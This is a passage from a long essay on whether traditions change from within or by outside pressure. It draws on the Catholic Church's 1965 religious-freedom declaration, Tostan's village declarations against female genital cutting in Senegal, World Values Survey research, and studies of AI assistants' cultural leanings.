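The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, a convert to Catholicism, offers a way to judge such changes without requiring every new statement to agree with every old one. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argues that people always reason within some tradition, using standards that earlier members worked out. He acknowledges a large debt to Newman but wants an account that fits any tradition of inquiry, including the sciences.

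Members of a tradition normally run into problems and solve some of them. Sometimes, though, a tradition stops making progress by its own standards. Its old methods only turn up new contradictions, and its members can no longer settle their disputes. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. To get out of it, members need new ideas that solve the intractable problems and explain why the tradition couldn't solve them before. The ideas must do both while keeping some basic continuity with the beliefs that had defined the tradition.

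The new ideas may come from a rival. MacIntyre thinks that to learn from a rival, some members have to know its way of thinking almost as well as their own, as a person may learn a second language until it is like a first. A crisis can also end in defeat. Members may find that the rival explains their failure better than they can, and that nothing continuous with their old beliefs will repair it. They would then have good reason to join the rival. That would end the tradition, but it is hard to call it assimilation if nobody pressured them.

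The Church of the 1950s fits this account fairly well. Catholics were asking communist governments for a freedom that Catholic governments denied to Protestants, and the distinction between thesis and hypothesis explained this inconsistency but didn't make it look any better. Murray knew both traditions from the inside. He attributed the failure to the popes' having mistaken one kind of liberalism for the only kind and relied on an outdated picture of the ruler. The old teaching that faith must be free gave the new position continuity with the tradition.

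The second condition is the hardest to meet. The bishops admit in the declaration that Christians have sometimes acted against the spirit of the Gospel, but they don't mention *Quanta Cura* or say what was wrong with it. They adopted the solution without finishing the explanation, which is partly why Pink, Noonan and the traditionalists can still disagree about what happened.

If MacIntyre is right, outside influence alone doesn't make a change inauthentic. The declaration owed a great deal to the American constitution and to the experience of living under dictators, but what matters is whether members could justify the change with Catholic reasons. A bishop who said that force can't produce faith, and that the Church had been wrong to let rulers try, was giving such a reason, while one who said only that the modern world now expects religious freedom would have been reporting pressure.

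Most of the pressure in this case came from inside the Church. No government made the bishops vote for the declaration, though few states would still have enforced the old ideal for them. The person most clearly silenced was Murray, by his own superiors. Bishops wrote and amended the drafts, 70 of them still voted no at the end, and the Church plainly continued as an institution.

### Could an AI system supply the explanation?

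Suppose the bishops of 1964 had been able to use an AI system as capable as today's, and it had read every papal letter in Latin overnight and written Murray's explanation with better citations. If ideas from outside the tradition don't spoil a development, it is hard to see why an author from outside it would. The bishops could have checked whether Leo XIII wrote what the system attributed to him.

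But the bishops could also test their assistant as the sect could test its own, by asking it to explain, in equally Catholic terms, why the idea of a right to religious freedom had been the mistake. It could cite Augustine on the Donatists, make a version of Pink's argument, and blame the twentieth century's troubles on governments that recognized no religious truth. If both explanations were persuasive, neither would prove much, and the bishops would still have to decide which one described their own failure.

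They might decide partly on grounds like Beran's. He had seen what the memory of forced conversion did to Catholicism in Bohemia, and he knew what it was like to have a government act against his conscience. An AI system or a good historian could have made the same point about Hus, but Beran made it as a Catholic bishop admitting to other bishops what their Church had done.

It is reasonable to require that enough of the people whom the tradition trusts can follow the explanation, find faults in it and change it. Requiring every member to work it out alone would be too much. Most Catholics have never read Murray, and many bishops probably relied on colleagues who had, as members of any large tradition do. The bishops of 1965 met the more reasonable requirement, since they accepted Murray's conclusion and rebuilt part of the argument for it. If an AI system had supplied an argument that none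 of them could follow, as the sect's scholars might be unable to follow the assistant's, the system would have taken over the bishops' job of teaching the Church.

### The Vatican on AI and moral judgement

The Vatican has not treated this question at length, but its statements about AI suggest an answer. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by its offices for doctrine and for culture and education, states that only a human being is truly a moral agent, because only a human being can listen to conscience, choose freely and accept the consequences. It adds that people who follow an AI system's results remain responsible for the power they have handed over. It also warns users against depending too much on AI for their decisions, and notes that technologies carry their makers' worldview and can influence consciences.

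In a passage on human relationships, the 2025 text quotes the 1965 declaration's description of people who tell one another what they have discovered and so "help one another in the search for truth." The bishops gave this as a reason to leave people free to talk about religion, and the 2025 text uses it to explain what people might lose if they talked to machines instead of to one another.

The note's argument about responsibility may outlast its argument about what AI can do. The note says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment," but better systems could make that false. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the systems' ability. A bishop who adopts a brilliant argument from a machine has to answer for it just as he would if the argument were poor.

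Pope Leo XIV has since put more weight on experience. He signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on May 15, 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). On October 30, he quoted its argument that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, don't mature through relationships and don't know from the inside what responsibility means (Leo XIV, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). His audience of AI scientists included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

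In the same address, Leo said that people must never delegate decisions that affect human life, freedom and the use of force, and that these must stay under effective and informed human control. His examples came from war and border control, not doctrine. But if the Church wants a person to be accountable for an entry in a border database, it presumably wants the same for its teaching about God.

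People can still use AI to search the archives, translate the Church Fathers or draft objections to a bishop's favorite argument. An AI system's lack of experience is no reason to doubt its account of what Leo XIII wrote in 1885. That lack matters more when people have to judge what coercion does to a believer, and most of all when members of a tradition have to admit that it was wrong. An AI system could tell the bishops that Pius IX had made a mistake, as any Protestant could have in 1864, but Catholics had to say so themselves for the Church to change its teaching.

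## Village declarations in Senegal: reflection led by an outside facilitator

In 1997 a class of women in Malicounda Bambara, a village in western Senegal, announced in front of journalists that they would stop having their daughters' genitals cut. Like the bishops in 1965, they gave up an old position publicly and in their own name. But Tostan, an outside organization, had run the class where they discussed the practice, and its staff had suggested telling the rest of the village what they were learning.

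By 2011, 5,315 communities in Senegal had taken part in similar declarations, according to Oxfam's *Communities Changing Social Norms to End Female Genital Cutting in West Africa*. These declarations are among the closest parallels to what an AI facilitator might do for a tradition, because outsiders arranged long, structured discussions and the villagers then decided what to do.

Female genital cutting means removing some or all of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It can cause infections, heavy bleeding and difficult births. Most women in the villages where Tostan worked had been cut as small children.

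### The classes and the first declarations

Molly Melching, an American living in Senegal, founded Tostan in 1991. *Evaluation of the Long-term Impact of the TOSTAN Programme* (Diop, Moreau and Benga, 2008) describes its classes in the late 1990s, in which about 30 women in each village met three times a week for one to two years. A facilitator taught them in their own language, and the village housed and fed the facilitator and built the classroom. The women studied hygiene, vaccination, bookkeeping, leadership, democracy and women's health, and only one session covered female genital cutting.

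By 2001 Tostan had reorganized the course around human rights, problem solving, hygiene and health. Each participant "adopted" a friend and passed on what she had learned. One woman came away asking why a village chief couldn't be a woman.

The women of Malicounda had consulted their chief and their imam, who told them that stopping female genital cutting would not compromise their religion. But the women spoke only for the participants in their class, and other people insulted and threatened them. Some accused them of having taken money.

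Demba Diawara, an imam who led the nearby village of Keur Simbara, at first opposed promoting the change. Tostan's staff asked him to talk it over with his relatives, and two weeks later he came back in favor. He also saw what had gone wrong in Malicounda. The people of Keur Simbara married into ten other villages, and if they stopped alone, nobody would marry their children. So he and others went from village to village. In Diabougou the argument reportedly came to blows, but in February 1998 representatives of thirteen villages met there and made a joint declaration. In 2002, about 300 villages joined a declaration at Karcia, in the southern region of Kolda.

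### Mackie: why families have to stop together

The political scientist Gerry Mackie had already published an explanation of the problem Diawara noticed, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). He compared cutting with the Chinese custom of binding girls' feet, which lasted a thousand years and then ended in a single generation. He argued that both practices began as ways for powerful men to control their many wives, and that both continued because each family expected other families to require them in a bride. Melching describes the mothers' motives similarly in UNFPA's *Ending harmful practices through community led social change*: "Women do not want to harm their daughters; they want them to succeed."

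Suppose 100 families marry among themselves. Each family values a daughter's marriage at 10 points and puts the harm of cutting at 4. Every family will accept a cut bride, so a family that has its daughter cut gets 10 − 4 = 6 points. Only families that have stopped cutting will accept an uncut bride. If a share *p* of the families has stopped, an uncut girl's chance of marrying is *p*, and her family can expect 10*p* points. Stopping is better only if 10*p* is greater than 6, so more than 60 families have to stop.

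All 100 families would be better off if they stopped together, with 10 points each instead of 6. But a family that stops alone expects almost nothing. If 50 families stop, each expects 5 points and will be tempted to go back. If 70 stop, each expects 7, and the other 30 would do better to join them. A joint declaration can take families past the threshold in one step, and it lets each family see that the others are joining.

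The classes can lower the threshold. If the women learn more about the dangers and come to put the harm at 6 points, having a daughter cut is worth only 4 points, and just over 40 families are enough. The number falls further if families also promise that their sons will marry uncut girls, because a small group can then arrange marriages within itself. Chinese reformers used this kind of pledge against footbinding. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal had reinvented it without knowing about his article.

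Marriage may not be the whole explanation. By 2006, parents in the villages that UNICEF's researchers visited worried more that an uncut girl would get pregnant before marriage than that she would stay single. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues, who studied cutting in Senegal and The Gambia, found in 2011 that being cut mattered a good deal for a young woman's acceptance among other women, especially older ones. If so, a family would still find it hard to stop alone, but a pledge about marriage would solve only part of the problem.

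Mackie's account bears on assimilation because it distinguishes what people do from what they would choose together. Families that kept the practice only because of one another's expectations didn't have to abandon a conviction when they stopped. But the imam of Karcia told researchers that Islam required the circumcision of girls as well as boys. A man who believes that has a reason to continue no matter how many of his neighbors stop, and only a religious argument is likely to change his mind.

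### What changed in the villages

*The Tostan program* (Diop, Faye and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 villages in Kolda that had the classes with 20 that did not. The researchers interviewed people before the classes began and again about two years later. Melching co-wrote the study, and Tostan and its partners chose the program villages themselves rather than at random.

Before the classes, 72 percent of women in the program villages approved of cutting. Afterward, 16 percent of the women who had attended approved, as did 28 percent of their neighbors. Approval also fell in the comparison villages, from 89 to 60 percent, perhaps partly because people there could hear Tostan's radio broadcasts. The villages differed more sharply in whether daughters were cut. Among girls aged five to ten whose mothers had attended, the uncut share rose from 21 to 49 percent, while in the comparison villages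 it stayed at about 20 percent.

The rise to 49 percent looks too large to be entirely real. Cutting can't be undone, and many of these girls had already been cut before the classes started. Judging by the study's figures for younger girls, probably no more than about 40 percent of the group would have been uncut even if every family had stopped at once. The researchers interviewed partly different families each time, which may explain some of the gap. Some parents may also have hidden that their daughters had been cut, since Senegal had made cutting a crime in 1999.

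UNICEF's *Évaluation à long terme du programme de Tostan au Sénégal* (2008) reports a 2006 survey of about 900 women in 53 villages, conducted at least six years after the declarations. In villages that had taken the classes and made a declaration, 15 percent of girls under ten were cut, compared with 47 percent in villages that had done neither. But cutting had already been less common in the program villages, where 65 percent of women in their twenties had been cut, compared with 86 percent in the comparison villages. Cutting had therefore become much rarer in both groups, though it had fallen faster where Tostan worked.

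A study of Tostan's program in Mali also had the problem of unequal starting points. At the outset, 8 percent of the program group and 25 percent of the comparison group opposed cutting, according to *A realist synthesis of controlled studies to determine the effectiveness of interventions*.

UNICEF's researchers found no improvement in vaccination or in the share of women giving birth at clinics. Villagers could agree among themselves to stop a custom, but vaccinations and clinic births also required nurses, which an agreement couldn't provide.

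The declarations don't reliably show how many families have stopped cutting. Some villages that UNICEF counted as taking part had only heard about a party nearby and sent a few people, who learned its purpose when they arrived. Only 8 percent of girls under ten had been cut in the seven villages that joined a declaration without first taking the classes, but that figure is based on just 95 girls, and most of those villages took the classes later. About a quarter of the women from the Kolda classes who had heard of the Karcia declaration attended it. Oxfam's estimate that 5.5 million people in West Africa have publicly declared an end to cutting presumably counts everyone who lives in the villages, including babies and people who disagreed.

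Declarations seem to work better when someone follows up on them. *What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation?*, a review of research from 2008 to 2020, rates declarations as highly effective when organizers do so. In the villages UNICEF studied, most of the committees responsible for following up had disappeared.

News reports from 2026 suggest that the work is unfinished. Mansaly, in *MGF au Fouladou*, puts the rate of cutting in Kolda at 38 percent. Around 1999, researchers had estimated it at 88 percent among women, though the two figures may not cover the same ages. Gueye (2026) reports in *55 villages de Mampatim déclarent l'abandon de l'excision et des mariages d'enfants* that 55 villages in the Mampatim district of Kolda declared in November that they were giving up cutting and child marriage. A declaration at Mampatim in 2001 had already included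 108 villages.

The next day, after a baby died following a secret cutting in the village of Sadatou, a Tostan coordinator admitted that some communities still resisted but said the practice had declined greatly (Gueye, 2026, in *Affaire du nourrisson excisé*). allAfrica's *Lutte contre les MGF* (2026) reports that officials and local groups in the neighboring region of Sédhiou had met in September to plan how to prevent relapses after declarations.

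### Whose change was it?

People who see the change as the villagers' own can point to how much the villagers altered Tostan's methods. Diawara turned a statement by one class into an agreement among villages that intermarry. Tostan began admitting men after they complained about being left out. The villagers also found their own reasons to stop cutting. One chief said cutting had nothing to do with Islam. The president of the women's group in Diabougou had fiercely opposed stopping, but later said a person of honor who makes a promise in front of everyone has to keep it. Members could accept these reasons by their own standards, as authentic development requires.

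Critics can point to the program's funding and its stated goal. UNICEF, the World Bank and the German development agency GTZ paid for classes in Kolda. GTZ's money for the 2001 round came from a project to eliminate female genital cutting. Diop, Moreau and Benga describe public declarations against harmful practices as the program's ultimate goal. No funder was paying for classes that might end with a declaration in favor of cutting. A few villagers told researchers that giving up cutting had been a condition for getting the classes.

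Some of the first women to abandon female genital cutting felt deceived. They had given up a mark of their ethnic identity and been insulted for it, and in their view Tostan disappeared once it had what it wanted. They also saw later villages get more money than theirs had.

Both sides have a good case because they mostly answer different questions. Outsiders put cutting on the agenda and hoped for a particular answer. Villagers worked out how to stop without losing their marriage partners, and they had to convince one another. The communities also kept their languages, their mosques and the ties between villages.

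A village could also refuse the class. In one village in Kolda, the chief disliked the lesson on cutting and wanted the class closed, and people talked of tearing down the classroom hut and expelling the facilitator. Refusing to give up cutting became harder after the 1999 law. In Diop and colleagues' study, a young woman said people were frightened because a whole family near Dabo had gone to prison. Village chiefs can also fine people who break a pledge, according to *Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa*. Fear of prison can't explain the first declarations, which came before the law, but it probably explains part of what happened later. Cutting is also coercive, though, since a girl of three can't refuse it. Even Peetush, who objects to liberalizing other peoples, would hold every nation to a minimum of human rights.

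The law may also have strengthened religious support for cutting. Before the classes, 14 percent of men in the program villages thought their religion recommended it. Two years later, 34 percent of the men who had attended thought so, as did 40 percent of those who had not. Diop and colleagues attribute the rise to a prominent Pulaar religious leader who spoke out for the practice after the government banned it.

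### An-Na'im: arguing from inside

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar, would not have been surprised by that reaction. He studied with Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, an Islamic reformer whom Sudan's government executed in 1985, and has spent much of his career on how Muslims can come to accept human rights as Muslims. In *Human Rights in Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (1992), which he edited, he argues that people will reliably respect these rights only if they find them legitimate by the standards of their own culture, and that a treaty or a foreign campaign can't provide that legitimacy.

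He thinks insiders can usually find support for change within their own culture, because every culture contains rival interpretations and people with an interest in each. His hardest example is the amputation of a thief's hand, which the Quran prescribes. A believer can't simply call a punishment from God cruel, but he can argue from Islamic sources that its conditions are so strict that a court should hardly ever impose it.

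Outsiders can help by sharing their experience and by defending the reformers' freedom to speak. An-Na'im thinks they must not dictate the result, or even seem to, because opponents will then call the reformers foreign agents. This is roughly what happened to the women of Malicounda. Diawara had a much better chance because he was an imam talking to his relatives.

An-Na'im also asks outsiders to let people from the other culture question the outsiders' own culture. By that standard, the program in Kolda was one-sided, because nobody from Kolda taught classes in Germany about which German customs to give up.

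His approach is slow and depends on a respected insider who is willing to argue for the change. If every imam in the area had agreed with the one in Karcia, reformers would have had a much weaker case, and families would have gone on cutting girls. An-Na'im can reply that a ban the villagers reject may not protect girls either, since families can cut them in secret. Secrecy also makes it harder to get help when something goes wrong.

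### An AI system in the facilitator's place

An AI system could run the next round of classes in Pulaar, teaching the health lessons, asking the same open questions, and explaining how infections spread as often as needed. It could also help with Mackie's problem by asking each family in private how many others would have to stop before that family would. In the numerical example, every family would answer 60 or a little more. If enough families were willing, the system could announce that, and if too few were, it would not reveal who had agreed.

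But families would have to believe the announcement. The delegates at Diabougou met face to face and knew who kept their promises. It would be safer if the system did the private counting and the villages then met to make the promise in person.

The same tool would work on customs that no outsider wants to abolish. Traders who speak Pulaar in the market only because everyone else does could use it to switch to French together. Each trader might welcome the change, as each immigrant family in Montreal welcomed its English school, but their grandchildren might grow up without Pulaar. So it matters who decides which customs people are asked about.

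An AI system could also repeat one mistake in many villages at once. Tostan needed a facilitator in every village, and in 2001 it recruited them from the participating communities. These facilitators could try different approaches, and Diawara had time to correct the first approach after it had harmed only one village. If one system had taught the method of Malicounda in 5,000 villages in the same month, thousands of women might have faced the insults. The company could fix the mistake quickly everywhere, but it would first have to learn about it from people who might not know whom to tell.

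An AI system might also argue better than any facilitator, and experiments have begun to measure how much assistants can sway the people who use them. But in Senegal, it also mattered who was speaking. The women who went from Malicounda to talk with the women of Keur Simbara about cutting came from the same tradition and had already faced consequences for stopping. An AI system doesn't share that risk, because it has no daughter to marry off and no neighbors to face if its advice turns out badly.

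An AI assistant would also be harder to expel than an outside facilitator. A village can close a class by tearing down the hut, but it can't close one that is on everybody's phone. But some women in Kolda missed the classes because their husbands forbade them to go, and an assistant on a phone could reach those women whether or not their village had agreed to it.

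## Values in many countries since 1981: did modernization make cultures alike?

A survey that began in 1981 and now covers most of the world offers broader evidence on how commonly traditions liberalized as their countries modernized, and on whether modernization made cultures alike. One province and a few thousand villages are too small a sample to answer either question.

Modernization theory holds that economic development changes a society's culture in broadly predictable ways. Its older form was also a theory of assimilation. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker recall in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000) that, well into the twentieth century, many people thought non-Western societies could modernize only by giving up their own cultures for Western ways. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* compares this view of modernity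 to radiation, which has much the same effect in New Guinea as in Burkina Faso.

### Ten items and two scales

The World Values Survey has covered more than 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. Interviewers ask people how important God is in their lives, whether divorce is ever justifiable, which qualities children should learn at home, and how much they trust others, among other things. Each round, or wave, uses a new sample, so researchers can track changes in a country but not in individual people.

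Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, found that countries' average answers to many questions are correlated. In countries where most people call God very important, for example, most also want children to be obedient. He used factor analysis, which finds such clusters of questions and gives the most weight to the questions that fit each cluster best. According to *Exploring the Unknown*, two scales accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty measures of basic values. Researchers found the same two scales when they repeated the analysis with 23 more countries.

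One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. It depends most on how important God is to people and whether they want children to learn obedience and religious faith. The other items are about abortion, national pride and respect for authority.

The other scale runs from survival to self-expression values. Countries score higher on it when more people

- put self-expression and quality of life ahead of economic and physical security,
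- say they are happy,
- have signed a petition or would sign one,
- think homosexuality is sometimes justifiable, and
- trust other people.

A country's score rises when its people's average answers change, which can happen for very different reasons. After a war ends, a country may rise on the self-expression scale because its people are happier, even if they are no more tolerant of their neighbors than before. Neither scale directly measures whether people are free to question or leave a tradition. A Catholic who accepted the Church's 1965 declaration on religious freedom would still have given the same answers about God. Conversely, a country whose government stamped out religion and punished anyone who questioned the official philosophy would score as highly secular.

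### Inglehart and Baker: change that leaves differences in place

Inglehart and Baker used the first three waves, which covered 65 societies with three-quarters of the world's population. They found that economic development goes with a shift away from absolute rules and toward values that are more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory. Inglehart explains this shift by arguing that people form their values largely in youth, and that those who grow up without fear of poverty care more about self-expression. If so, a country changes mainly as younger generations replace older ones, much as churchgoing fell in Quebec after 1960.

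But societies with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still differed in ways that their wealth could not explain. The sociologist Haller (2002), in *Theory and Method in the Comparative Study of Values*, points out that in Inglehart and Baker's analysis, a country's religious history and communist past predicted its position on the secular-rational scale better than its income did. Bangladesh and the United States both scored as traditional, while Estonia and Sweden scored as secular.

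More important for minorities, they also found that members of different religions within a country gave much more similar answers than people in different countries did. Inglehart and Baker think schools and mass media pass on a national culture to everyone, including people whose ancestors had another faith.

This makes the survival of differences less reassuring. The differences that lasted were mostly between nations, which usually have their own schools and broadcasters. A religious minority whose children attend the majority's schools may already think much as its neighbors do. Patten's account of cultural continuity would lead us to expect this, since it focuses on who brings up the children. But a comparison at one time can't show whether such minorities used to be more distinctive, and the survey isn't designed to study small ones.

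### Jackson and Medvedev: countries moving apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the same survey to ask whether countries were becoming more alike. They analyzed 40 questions that appeared in all seven completed waves, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and then the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how much the countries differ.

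The spread between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. The trend across all 40 questions was much weaker, with a standardized effect of 0.17, where 0 means no trend and 1 means a perfectly steady one. Countries diverged most on questions about individual freedom. How closely a question was tied to religion did not reliably predict divergence.

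The change was large in some countries, such as Australia and Pakistan. The share of Australians who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent when interviewers first asked to 18 percent in the most recent surveys. Among Pakistanis, it rose from 32 percent to 49 percent.

On the seven questions with the most divergence, average answers became more liberal in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Neighboring countries became more alike even as values diverged worldwide. Most of the divergence happened before about 2010. In the 33 countries with data from each of the last three decades of the study, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change in distinctiveness in the 2010s. Since these were the same countries throughout, new countries joining the survey can't explain the increase.

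A newer study fits part of each account. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 unwritten rules for everyday behavior, using data from 25,422 people in 90 societies. It reports that these rules have loosened over time but still differ between societies.

Jackson and Medvedev's data stop in 2022, before most people had used an AI assistant, and the next full test will take a while. The World Values Survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish by the end of 2028, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. The European Values Study, a sister project, started new fieldwork in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*.

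### How both findings can be true

Arden and Belmar are two invented countries whose acceptance of divorce is scored from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). In 1981 Arden's average is 0.40 and Belmar's is 0.30. Over the next forty years, average income doubles twice in both countries.

If each doubling adds 0.10 to the score in both places, Arden reaches 0.60 and Belmar 0.50. Both have become more accepting, but the difference between them, which may come from their religious histories, is still 0.10. This is a simplified example of what Inglehart and Baker found.

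But wealth may have a stronger effect in Arden. If each doubling adds 0.20 there and only 0.075 in Belmar, Arden reaches 0.80 and Belmar 0.45. Tolerance has still risen with income in both countries, and Belmar is now more accepting than Arden was in 1981, but the gap between them has grown from 0.10 to 0.35.

The gap would have grown even more if Belmar had stayed at 0.30, or had fallen to 0.20 because its people reacted against Arden's example. All three histories count as divergence, but Belmar liberalized in only one of them.

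Hong Kong and Canada are real countries that resemble the version in which both rise. Income per person in each roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. But the two came much closer together on whether responsibility is an important quality in a child. The share of people who named it rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada.

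Jackson and Medvedev suspect that wealth encourages tolerance more in the West, where people already had a strong tradition of individual rights. Elsewhere, growing wealth may even give people the confidence to reaffirm their own traditions. But some countries may just be changing later. If values change mainly by generation, a country that became rich in 1990 would still have had many people in 2020 who grew up poor. Belmar could fall behind Arden for forty years and then catch up over the next forty. The slowdown in divergence after 2010 is consistent with either a delay or a lasting gap.

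Either way, the survey so far gives little support to the idea that modernization has made the world's nations alike, at least in what their people say about sex, divorce and obedience.

### Eisenstadt's many modernities

The Israeli sociologist S. N. Eisenstadt had already given a reason to expect this. In his lead essay for the *Dædalus* issue *Multiple Modernities* (2000), he argued that modernity and Westernization are different. Cities, mass education and modern states spread across the world, but people organized them differently, drawing on their own histories. Educated people in Asia and Africa often took up Western ideas about nations and rights while rejecting the assumption that the West should lead.

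One of Eisenstadt's examples is Japan, which built a modern state and economy, but whose people drew no sharp line between the state and the rest of society, and whose main protest movements did not oppose the state on principle. Eisenstadt thinks this helped give the Japanese a modern identity unlike any other. Japan's answers to Jackson and Medvedev's 40 survey questions are fairly close to those of Germany and New Zealand. This complicates the example a little, though a country can have unusual institutions and still give fairly ordinary survey answers.

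On Eisenstadt's account, modern societies are alike in that people no longer take the social order for granted. They know that others live differently and that they could change their own arrangements. He includes religious fundamentalists, many of whom reject the Enlightenment but also set out to rebuild society by deliberate political action, as modern revolutionaries do, and know they are competing with other visions of society. People who know the alternatives well can therefore make a tradition stricter.

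Eisenstadt's thesis is hard to test, though. If every industrial society counts as having its own modernity, then no amount of similarity between them could prove him wrong. He admits that anyone who speaks of many modernities has to explain what they have in common, but the thesis also leaves open how different they have to be. France and Germany, for example, organized their schools and churches differently, yet few people would say that this kept them from becoming alike in most of the ways that matter here.

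### Is the map a scale of progress?

Researchers often plot countries on a map, with secular-rational values toward the top and self-expression values toward the right. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity's movement toward the upper right as an "emancipatory moral progression." *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release from Leuphana University Lüneburg, the university of the survey's vice-president, Christian Welzel, has the heading "Positive moral development continues."

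Someone who thinks people owe obedience to God and their parents has good reason to object. The map places Sweden near the top right and Morocco near the bottom left, and these descriptions make that difference a moral ranking. According to the survey's own description, the scale indicates how far people plan their lives independently of their kin, but the word "survival" suggests that people at that end are too worried about food and safety to think of anything higher. A woman who turns down a job abroad to look after her father may be secure, and may have thought about the choice for years.

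Haller would rename both scales. He calls the traditional to secular-rational scale mainly a measure of religion, and thinks "civic sense" would be a better name for much of what the other scale covers. He also objects to the mix of items. He argues that happiness isn't a value, and that the security item comes partly from a question about whether fighting inflation should be a political priority. Researchers who asked about unemployment instead got noticeably different results. Haller sees no reason to treat Scandinavia's low religiosity as the modern pattern that everyone else will follow. He thinks Inglehart's theory implies that all societies follow one path, although Inglehart denied this.

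New names would not change people's answers. Australians became more accepting of divorce, whether or not anyone calls that progress, so the objection does little to weaken Jackson and Medvedev's findings on single questions. It is a stronger objection to using the map to measure how well people have reflected. None of the ten items measures how well someone cares for a widowed aunt. If a community thought hard about family duty and came to take it more seriously, its position on the map might not move, or might move toward "survival." Anyone who judged the community by the map, or by an AI model that leans toward Western answers, could wrongly conclude that it had not reflected.

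### What the surveys can't explain

A survey score alone can't show whether a change came from within a tradition. Estonia and Sweden, for example, are both highly secular. Haller attributes this in Estonia partly to decades of state socialism. In Sweden, he thinks a strong welfare state took over much of what churches used to do for the poor, the sick and the old. Soviet officials who coerced people by closing churches and Swedish voters who freely supported public nursing homes could therefore have helped produce the same survey result.

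If Haller is right about welfare, some people may also leave a church without changing their beliefs much. They may have relied on it for schooling or help in old age, and stopped going once the government provided both. Where the state is weak, religious communities still provide such help, and joining one is a sensible way to get it. Reflection on whether God exists may have little to do with the decision to join or leave.

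Schooling is even harder to interpret. Jackson and Medvedev cite research finding that more educated people around the world tend to be culturally closer to Americans. School may have taught them to question what they inherited, given them American books, or prepared them for jobs in which Western manners are an advantage. Students get all of this together, and the survey records only their views as adults, so it can't separate these influences.

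Comparing rich and poor countries doesn't solve the problem. Haller points out that poor farming countries today are not like European or Japanese farming societies of the past, so we can't use Bangladesh as a substitute for an earlier Sweden. A pattern among countries also may not hold among the people in them. Rich countries could be more secular than poor ones even if, within each country, the rich went to church more often than the poor.

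The people whose traditions are most at risk may not appear in the data. Jackson and Medvedev warn that the samples can miss Indigenous populations. In a country of ten million, a sect of 3,000 is 0.03 percent of the population, so a random sample of 1,500 people would probably include none of its members. The sect could liberalize, become stricter or disappear between two survey waves without changing the national average.

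To separate the effects of reflection from those of wealth, schooling and foreign pressure, researchers would need a different kind of study. They would have to give randomly chosen people new arguments or a new adviser, and compare them with others whose lives were otherwise the same.

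## Experiments with AI assistants: effects on users' writing and values

Since 2024, researchers have begun running experiments of this kind with an AI assistant as the adviser. The experiments are small, the longest lasted about two weeks, and none was designed to study members of a non-liberal tradition. But unlike surveys, they can show whether talking to an assistant changes what people write and care about.

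### The models' own leanings

An assistant that starts from one culture's assumptions may bring them into every conversation. Researchers usually identify these assumptions by giving a model the questions from a large survey and comparing its answers with those of people in each country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of five OpenAI GPT models, whose answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the researchers named in the prompt.

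In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. They put the questions to each model 50 times and compared the results with real scores for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five of the models scored closest to the United States: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The newer DeepSeek model differed from the United States by an average of less than 9 points per dimension, while both DeepSeek models differed from China by an average of more than 40.

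GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were exceptions to the pattern and came out closest to Iran. Many of Hofstede's questions are about jobs and bosses, so these distances are at best a rough guide to how a model would answer questions about marriage or God.

Switching to another company's assistant may not help a community much. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews research showing that separately trained models give similar answers even to open-ended questions, and that their default values resemble those of the United States and Protestant, English-speaking Europe. This is partly because people in some countries have written far more of the internet than people in others.

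It is also hard to find out who chose the models' values. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documentation for six families of models from five companies. All the developers wanted their models to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but they often left unclear who had decided on these aims and rarely explained which should take priority when they conflict. A community that asked who had set its alternatives might therefore get no clear answer, and perhaps no one chose the leanings that come from the training text.

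### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A user in Jordan could try to correct for this by telling the model where she lives. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested several ways of doing so in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026). They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for thirteen countries. In some prompts they only translated the question. In others they added that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how a person from there would answer.

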